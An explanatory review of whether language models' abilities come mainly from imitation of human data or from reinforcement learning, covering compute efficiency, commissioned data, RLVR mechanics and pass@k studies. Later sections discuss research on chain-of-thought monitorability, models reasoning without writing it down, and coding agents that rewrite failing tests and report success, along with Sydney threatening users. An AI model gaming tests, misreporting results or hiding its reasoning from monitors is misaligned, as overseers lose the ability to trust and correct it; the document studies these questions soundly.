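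The review describes experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of $3\times10^{16}$. Extending the trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, although that is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the trend holds, measured efficiency would rise every year because developers kept building larger models, even if nobody had improved the algorithm since the Transformer appeared. Byrnes objects to calling this continuing algorithmic progress, since the algorithm stays the same.

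Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, also raises the estimates. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. But researchers usually count only the student's compute, even though the student couldn't exist without the teacher. This matters most for estimates of how little compute developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because the best model has no better model to copy.

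Developers can also count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slow communication between them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, while outsiders, who see a bigger cluster running at the usual rate, attribute the whole gain to more compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains part of the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a fourfold improvement a year.

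In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, so compute alone leaves much of the progress unexplained. "Algorithmic" progress usually includes better data, so Kaplan's statement is compatible with Millidge's.

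### Giving older models the same practice

If better data explains why newer models do better, older models should catch up when they receive similar data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this on 53 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each test, they fitted the formula

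$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \lambda z + r$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ its pretraining compute, $r$ the accuracy of random guessing and $c$ the point at which models start to do better than random guessing. The variable $z$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\lambda$ is the difference in accuracy between newer and older models at equal compute. Newer models were ahead by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

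The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models' lead disappeared, with $\lambda$ small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models improved a great deal, some from the level of random guessing, while newer ones gained little. This suggests that the newer models had already trained on similar material. Some developers had openly added instructions and answers to their pretraining text, and Google chose the mix of text for its Gemma models partly by looking at benchmark results.

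As a check, the researchers took only older models and trained half of them on the practice material. That half gained a lead much like the one that newer models had. The lead disappeared again when the researchers then trained both halves on the material.

The MMLU material amounted to about 30 million tokens, while every model had been pretrained on at least 300 billion. That is at most one part in ten thousand, too little to teach 57 subjects, so the practice probably taught older models to use knowledge they already had. Results on two text-completion tests also support this explanation. Newer models showed no unusual advantage on these tests until the researchers rewrote the same questions in multiple-choice form.

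Much of what looked like a better way of learning therefore came from a small amount of relevant data, as the coverage claim would predict. But the data seems to have made existing knowledge usable more than it added knowledge. The result is old and concerns base models, so it gives no estimate for later reasoning models. Patel and Han's benchmarks are also mostly multiple-choice, so some of their factor of 12 may have the same cause.

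### From web pages to commissioned data

"Internet data" is a good description of what GPT-2 learned from, and still a reasonable one for most pretraining text, though developers now filter that text heavily. Microsoft, for example, built a capable model, MAI-Thinking-1, with 30 trillion tokens of human-made text. The term is a poor description of the data used in later training, because developers now pay for much of that data or generate it with models.

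Millidge describes companies paying doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and the reasoning in between. Companies also pay for practice environments for reinforcement learning and for recordings of people using them. Some of the environments are near-perfect copies of well-known shopping or travel websites. Two large suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around \$1 billion in 2025, mostly from AI developers as far as Millidge could tell. By 2026, according to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including environments.

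Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates that a billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at \$100 each, about the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time, or 100,000 much more elaborate ones at \$10,000 each. Training a model on one hard programming task might cost \$10 to \$1,000 in compute, so it would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on creating the task. The author believes that better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.

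Millidge argues that if companies have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models must lack the general ability to learn that people have. This inference is fair if models learn little from such data beyond the tasks it covers. But companies would also buy the data if models generalised fairly well but direct practice was more reliable. The spending shows that more data about a task is worth paying for, which supports a mild version of the coverage claim, but it doesn't show how far the benefit extends to other tasks.

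Data written by models is harder to classify. Training on it is still imitation learning, but the imitation explanation is about copying people. If a model rewords an encyclopedia article, the content still comes from people. But suppose a model trained with reinforcement learning attempts a programming problem a thousand times, only one attempt passes the tests, and another model is then trained on that attempt. The programming language and most of the techniques come from people, but the solution was chosen because it passed the tests, and perhaps no person had ever written it.

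When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, a sensible way to divide the credit is to check what the teacher could do before its reinforcement learning. If it already solved such problems regularly, the student is learning indirectly from human data. If it almost never solved them, the student is copying something that the teacher discovered by trial and error and that the human data lacked. Calling both cases imitation would make the explanation true of nearly any model, because every distilled skill would count as imitation, however the teacher acquired it.

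Developers have a growing reason to use data of this kind, because the supply of human text is limited. GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages came to about 9 billion tokens. About seven years later, Microsoft's model was trained on over 3,000 times as much, so the amount grew roughly threefold a year on average. At that rate, even a stock a hundred times larger than Microsoft's would last only about four years, so estimates of when the text will run out depend little on how much there is. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a forum post that shares Millidge's essay of the same name, mentions 2028 to 2031 and predicts slower progress afterwards.

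Patel and Han also point out that selecting from a fixed collection of data can improve it only so far. Pretraining progress would then depend on whether synthetic data can extend the collection without making models worse, which their experiment didn't test.

### Faster progress since 2024

Pretraining loss directly measures this form of imitation because it shows how well a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures after OpenAI had released its own, and warned that they don't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the losses of several OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of performance across many benchmarks.

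| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better prediction in pretraining can't explain these gains. Some may come from expert examples in supervised fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning, since neither affects pretraining loss.

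The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining then started to improve faster too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger models, better algorithms or more programming text could each have caused the faster decline, and the losses alone aren't enough to tell which did.

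One possible cause of faster progress is that AI systems now help build their successors. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR* (2026), gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

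METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though they think other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they are also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

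The finding counts against the idea that models improve mainly because developers train them on more and more human writing, since the amount people write did not double in October 2025. It is still compatible with Millidge's view, because AI assistants can improve data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who has observed that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by changing the mix of text, training a model and checking whether it does better. In that case, data would still drive progress, but people would do less and less of the work that goes into it.

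Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. If that is right, the older explanation, larger training runs that usually include more text, still holds for at least one leading developer. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, because AI assistance could contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress if it replaces gains that developers used to get more easily, for instance by filtering web text.

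## How reinforcement learning works and how much it changes a model

Pretraining loss explains little of the improvement in OpenAI's models from 2023 to late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) credits nearly all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss figures are rough, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period and measured loss on a small sample. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), but maintains that the training methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Both views can be right if reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly but the change matters a great deal.

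### One training step

RLVR tries to raise the average reward over the attempts $y$ that a model makes at a problem $x$. The model's weights $\theta$ affect this average only through the probabilities of the attempts. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the direction in which the average rises fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

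Nobody can list every possible attempt, but the right-hand side is itself an average over attempts, so a developer can estimate it from a sample. In a common version, the model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an attempt is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The training program then moves the weights a small distance in the direction

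$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $T_i$ is the attempt's length. The inner sum is what pretraining would use if the attempt were a piece of human text. RLVR therefore works like imitation learning on the model's own writing, except that it pushes the model towards the better attempts and away from the worse ones. Subtracting the group's average makes the estimate less noisy without biasing its direction. Real systems add refinements, such as limits on how much a single step can change the model.

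Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all eight primes | 77 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Leaves out 19 | 58 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Counts 9 as a prime | 86 | 0 | −0.25 |

The update makes every token of the first attempt more likely and every token of the other three less likely. In a simplified case, the model makes a single choice between a careful method, which it picks 25% of the time, and a careless one. If each method has one adjustable score and the step size is 1, the update multiplies the odds of the careful method by about 1.45, raising its probability to 33%. Real steps are much smaller, but training repeats them over many problems.

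The program doesn't identify which part of an attempt made it succeed. It reinforces a pointless remark in a successful attempt as strongly as the step that mattered, and it makes a sound step in a failed attempt less likely. Over many attempts, the effects on habits that are equally common in successes and failures roughly cancel out, so training mainly changes the habits that are more common in one than in the other.

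If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. According to Lambert, developers often discard such groups and choose problems that the model solves about 20 to 80% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time produces a group with both successes and failures 81% of the time. This falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to about one group in 600 at 0.01%.

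This is why RLVR needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 on. R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, learned to write long chains of thought without fine-tuning on worked examples, but pretraining had made its first correct answers possible.

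### Skill without human examples

In some settings, reinforcement learning can work without first imitating human data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began in 2017 with random weights and the rules of the game. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then used much the same method to reach superhuman strength in chess and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess.

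The method provides more information to learn from in each game than RLVR does in each attempt. Before every move, AlphaGo Zero explored many possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the moves this search favoured and the winner of the game. In effect, the network imitated a stronger version of itself, with detailed feedback on every move instead of only a single result at the end.

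Self-play also solved the problem of every attempt failing. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't tell which moves were better. AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent about as good as itself, so it won roughly half its games from the first day.

Go has other features that most work lacks. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate millions of games. Both players can see everything relevant, there are never more than 361 points to play on, and nobody disputes who won. A company can't launch the same product a million times, and its managers may disagree for years about whether the launch succeeded. Programming with tests and mathematics with a proof checker are closer to Go, because a computer can check the result. But they have no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level, and the number of possible next steps is far larger.

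Skill acquired this way can also be very narrow. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, says that DeepMind's superhuman Go agent couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games, practice at one game usually made it harder to learn another.

Byrnes uses Go to illustrate what it would mean for reinforcement learning to supply most of a model's ability. In 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over centuries. Language models, by contrast, first learn what people have already worked out, and RLVR then adjusts the result. Byrnes therefore argued in July 2026 that their ability still comes mostly from imitation, and that RLVR's contribution, though large, is much smaller.

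Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence. A reward carries little information compared with a page of text, and models still reason in readable language. Developers also keep buying expert-written examples for models to imitate, as well as practice environments. Byrnes also cites experiments in which models without RLVR, given enough attempts, solve many of the same problems as models trained with it, but cautions that these experiments used older open models.

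### How much a pass or fail can teach

The argument about information starts from how surprising a result is. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed or failed provides on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin, and no pass-or-fail result can carry more. Showing the model the right answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, which grows as the answer becomes less likely.

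| Success rate | Pass or fail (bits) | Seeing the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 13.3 |

A weak model therefore learns much more from being shown a correct answer than from being told that its own is wrong. It also spends only a small part of its training in the middle range of success rates, where results are informative. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of compute, as scaling trends suggest, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 spends most of its training at success rates so low that each result provides almost no information.

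Longer attempts widen the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning in information per token. By Oxford AIGI's estimates, a token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits to a model that knows nothing, and around 3 bits for most of pretraining, once the model can guess much of what comes next. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics contest, and a later version used about 23,000. Reinforcement learning at that length provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower.

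Oxford AIGI adds that these are upper limits and that models may fall well short of them in either kind of training. A reward for partial success can also carry more than one bit, although it isn't clear how much of the extra information a model could use.

Byrnes uses calculations like these to estimate that even if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information, and probably a similar share of the changes to the weights. The estimate for the weights is less well supported, because one reward affects the update for every token in the attempt, as the formula for $g$ shows. A single bit can therefore move the weights as far as thousands of tokens of text might. The amount of information limits how precisely training can choose the direction in which the weights move, but not how far they move.

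### Why a few bits can be enough

Some bits of information are also more useful than others. One reader of Byrnes's essay contrasted knowing which pastry a Norwegian bakery is famous for with knowing how to reason through a problem. Pretraining supplies a huge number of facts like the first, while a general method may be quite short. The reader pointed out that a complete reinforcement learning program fits into about 500 lines of code.

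Millidge, who at first found the information argument convincing, was puzzled by how well RLVR works in practice. It can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the signal in pretraining helps the model predict details that don't affect whether it can do the task, while a reward, though it may be only one bit, is about what the developer wants.

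To support this, Millidge points to the simpler method of fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. According to Millidge, this does worse than RLVR, even though it provides a signal at every token and should easily win if only the number of bits mattered. One likely reason is that successful attempts contain a lot of wording that didn't contribute to the success, and fine-tuning on successes alone reinforces all of it. RLVR also learns from failures, which contain much of the same wording, so the effects on irrelevant wording tend to cancel out. In experiments on school mathematics and a number puzzle, fine-tuning that used both successes and failures did about as well as RLVR.

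On this account, RLVR makes a small, very precise change to a model, which works only if the model already nearly has the skill. It could not teach a model English, because that requires far more bits of information than RLVR provides. Developers therefore use mid-training to make a model good enough at a hard task that some attempts succeed. This also explains why older game-playing agents needed so much practice. They had to learn everything from rewards, including how to recognize what was on the screen, whereas a language model starts with most of what it needs. Byrnes considers Millidge's explanation compatible with the claim that models get most of their ability from imitation.

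Reinforcement learning can supply a tiny share of the information in a model's training and still greatly change what the model can do. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, then spends the same compute on reinforcement learning, with attempts of 10,000 tokens that provide one bit each. If a token takes the same compute in both stages, pretraining offers about 11 terabytes of information and reinforcement learning 375 megabytes, or 0.003% as much. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 151 kilobytes could be enough to make a pretrained model perform well, and 375 megabytes would hold about 2,500 such programs. Their tasks were fairly easy, so this doesn't establish how much information research mathematics needs.

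### What developers spend on it

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with learning to predict data as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Lambert still thinks the comparison fits language models, but notes that reinforcement learning for agents may now use more compute than the comparison suggests.

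No leading developer publishes how it splits compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for its best models. Byrnes uses a rough guess of 20% for reinforcement learning and says it could be over half. The most specific public figure is for Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it had spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. Because Composer 1.5 is specialized for coding, its split may be a poor guide to general-purpose models. But the cost of post-training is rising elsewhere too. In a talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that the full post-training process is fast becoming as hard for outsiders to afford as pretraining was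 in early 2023.

Most of this compute goes into generating attempts rather than changing the weights. By Lambert's figures, generating the attempts for Olmo 3 took 5 to 14 times as much compute as learning from them. At that rate, a developer that spends half its training compute on reinforcement learning uses 3 to 8% of the total to update the model in that stage.

Spending on reinforcement learning is still hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR is a weak method. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. If RLVR contributed as little as its share of the information suggests, companies would do better to put the money into pretraining.

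A company that divides its budget well will move money between pretraining and RLVR until an extra dollar buys about the same improvement from either. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. By one common estimate, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss that can still be removed. Heavy spending on RLVR is therefore good evidence that more of it is worth buying, but it is little evidence of which method produced most of the finished model's ability.

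Byrnes adds that companies would gladly make the same small change by imitation, which would be much cheaper, and that they do so whenever another model already has the skill and they can train on its outputs. To surpass the best existing model, though, they have to pay for the trial and error.

### Readable reasoning

Byrnes takes models' chains of thought as a sign that RLVR has changed the models only moderately. A model that imitates human text will reason in something like human language. Under RLVR, the reward usually depends only on the final result, so the wording of the reasoning can drift towards whatever works best. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has joked that reinforcement learning has gone properly when a model stops thinking in English. In practice, chains of thought have developed some strange phrases and missing words, but they are nowhere near a string of random tokens.

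One problem with this inference is that the models' text is readable partly because developers train for it. Early reasoning models sometimes switched into Chinese or French halfway through a problem. Lambert notes that the developers of DeepSeek R1 and Magistral, a French model, responded by penalising changes of language during reasoning. Some developers also penalise a model for moving too far from the model it started as, although many dropped this penalty when training on mathematics.

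Ordinary language may also be a good medium for difficult reasoning, in which case models would keep using it even after a great deal of RLVR. Text can also stay readable while the computation that produces it changes. Reinforcement learning could change how a model judges which idea to pursue without changing the vocabulary it uses to write the idea down. Similarly, a chess master may see the right move at once and then explain it in words a beginner understands, even though most of the skill went into seeing it.

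Byrnes accepts that a model could pick up some new ways of thinking while its text stays readable, but doubts that it could be transformed. A teenager in a first number theory course could not follow the notes they would write decades later as a professional mathematician, even the parts in plain words. Since people can still follow most of what models write after RLVR, Byrnes concludes that the training has changed them less than those decades changed the mathematician. The comparison is suggestive, but it is about how much two sets of notes differ, and models have already learned from expert notes before RLVR begins.

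Research from late 2026 suggests that readability is an even less reliable measure. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what determines how much people can learn about an OpenAI model from its written reasoning. Base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the network's design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect indicators of how easily a model can be monitored, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

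draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes together with more unwritten reasoning. So imitation learning can itself move reasoning out of the text, and a chain of thought that reveals less is not necessarily a sign of more reinforcement learning. Nor does a readable one show that there has been little, because the part that RLVR changed may be the part the model no longer writes down.

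### Human-like or single-minded conduct

Byrnes also expects the two kinds of training to affect a model's behaviour differently. A model trained by imitation should act within the range of human behaviour, faults included. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, so a model that got its abilities that way should pursue the score by any means available, unless something in the reward discourages it. The more RLVR a developer adds, the more it should weaken the decency the model learned from people.

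A model can have goals without reinforcement learning. A base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, because that is what people write, and a harness that gives it tools can turn such predictions into actions. Models trained with reinforcement learning should differ from base models in how far they will go to reach a goal.

Byrnes's example of misbehaviour from imitation is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Byrnes says it had gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It professed love for a journalist and threatened users, which was alarming but recognisably human. Coding agents trained with RLVR misbehave differently. When a program fails a test, an agent will occasionally rewrite the test instead of fixing the program. Few human programmers would do this and then report success, but it is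 a natural result of training a system to make tests pass.

A researcher who works with such agents every day replied to Byrnes that the agents usually do what the user intended, even when they could easily cheat. Byrnes agrees that present models are ruthless only some of the time, and thinks a lot of imitation combined with some RLVR should produce this behavior. His explanation is reasonable, but nearly any mix of good and bad behavior would fit it, so the behavior offers little support for a particular split between imitation and RLVR.

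The amount of reinforcement learning may also matter less than what it rewards. According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, but also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can reduce the side effects of RLVR with methods such as inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable in that exercise, so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit.

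Imitation does not guarantee good conduct either. Human text includes the words of swindlers and fanatics and stories about aliens and murderous machines, and another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning could pick out and exaggerate any of these if they helped to raise the score. A clean test would be to give copies of one base model increasing amounts of RLVR on the same tasks, with no training in good behaviour, and count how often each copy cheats. Until someone does this with a leading model, it will be hard to separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effects of everything else developers change between models. Byrnes thinks the early signs are bad, because if RLVR is still a small part of what makes models capable and already causes visible cheating, more RLVR could cause much more cheating.

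## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out existing ones

A model that scores higher after RLVR may have learned something new, or it may just make better use of what it learned by imitation. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model many attempts and comparing its results with the trained model's. If the trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in any feasible number of attempts, some of its ability seems to come from trial and error instead of human text, which would count against the origin claim.

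### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
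| 0.01% | 3% | 10% |

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it will probably succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce, the trained model should be ahead at $k=1$, where $k$ is the number of attempts, and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows. The trained model should stay ahead even at large $k$ if RLVR adds new solutions.

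Given enough attempts, the base model can solve more problems than the trained model. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training makes it settle on an approach that solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only the first.

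Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, for example, pass@128 is about 75%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models in this way. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. They found similar results in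 programming and in questions about images, though the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In one group of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

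The researchers also trained a 7-billion model on 2,000 contest problems and tested it along the way. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

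After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is almost 30 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so repetition may cause some of the narrowing. Trained models also write less varied answers. Sampling from them more randomly helped a little at large $k$, but they still fell short of the base model.

A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every $k$. Imitation therefore extended what a model could solve, while RLVR did not. But R1 had itself been trained with RLVR, so the student may have been copying solutions that reinforcement learning helped to find.

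### Lucky guesses and limited attempts

Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the models' working on the hardest problems the models had solved. On school word problems, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without working. The base model then had valid working for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

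Judging the working is difficult. In one solution that the paper prints as correct, the base model answers a problem about 900 residents who own various things. It sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model, which evidently had the right method, reached the correct answer, 73, partly by luck.

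The answer also depends on how many attempts count as "feasible", and researchers have mostly set that number according to their computing budgets. If a model fails all 256 of its attempts, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it need not be zero. With an astronomically large number of attempts, even random typing would produce a proof.

A high pass@k is also useful only when someone can recognise the correct attempt. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries could help a mathematician with a proof checker, but not a patient who can't tell which of a thousand diagnoses is right.

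### Similar scores without reinforcement learning

If RLVR mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more likely, then a better way of choosing among those solutions should also improve its answers, without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A model normally produces a whole answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Their method aims to produce it with probability proportional to $p(x)^{\alpha}$. They used $\alpha=4$, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

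Lowering the temperature does something similar, but it adjusts one token at a time without accounting for what follows. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a single answer, while another has a probability of 60% and leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each overall. With $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, so it favors the second. The new method weights them by $0.4^2$ and $3\times0.2^2$, so it favors the first, which leads to the most likely complete answer.

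There are too many possible answers to list, so the program approximates by rewriting. It writes 192 tokens, goes back to a random point, writes a new continuation and tends to keep whichever version has the higher probability under the model. It does this ten times before moving on, without using any information about whether an answer is correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with RLVR on mathematics problems for comparison.

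| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Rewriting | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RLVR | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the temperature alone produced most of the gain. Rewriting came close to RLVR in mathematics and science and did better in programming, although the RLVR model had been trained only on mathematics. Rewriting used nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. It works only where the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, whereas RLVR can reward a correct answer even if it is unlikely. These particular problems therefore needed little discovery, but harder ones may need more.

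Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used an even cruder method. They made thousands of copies of a model, added random noise to the weights of each, and scored the copies on a small set of training problems. They then answered new problems by taking a vote among the best 50. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. The comparison favours the random method because it set 50 votes against a single attempt, and the models trained with reinforcement learning also improved with voting.

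On school word problems, the method raised one model's score by about 31 percentage points. Of these, 19 came from putting answers in the format the marking program required, and 12 from solving problems the model had got wrong. A large part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

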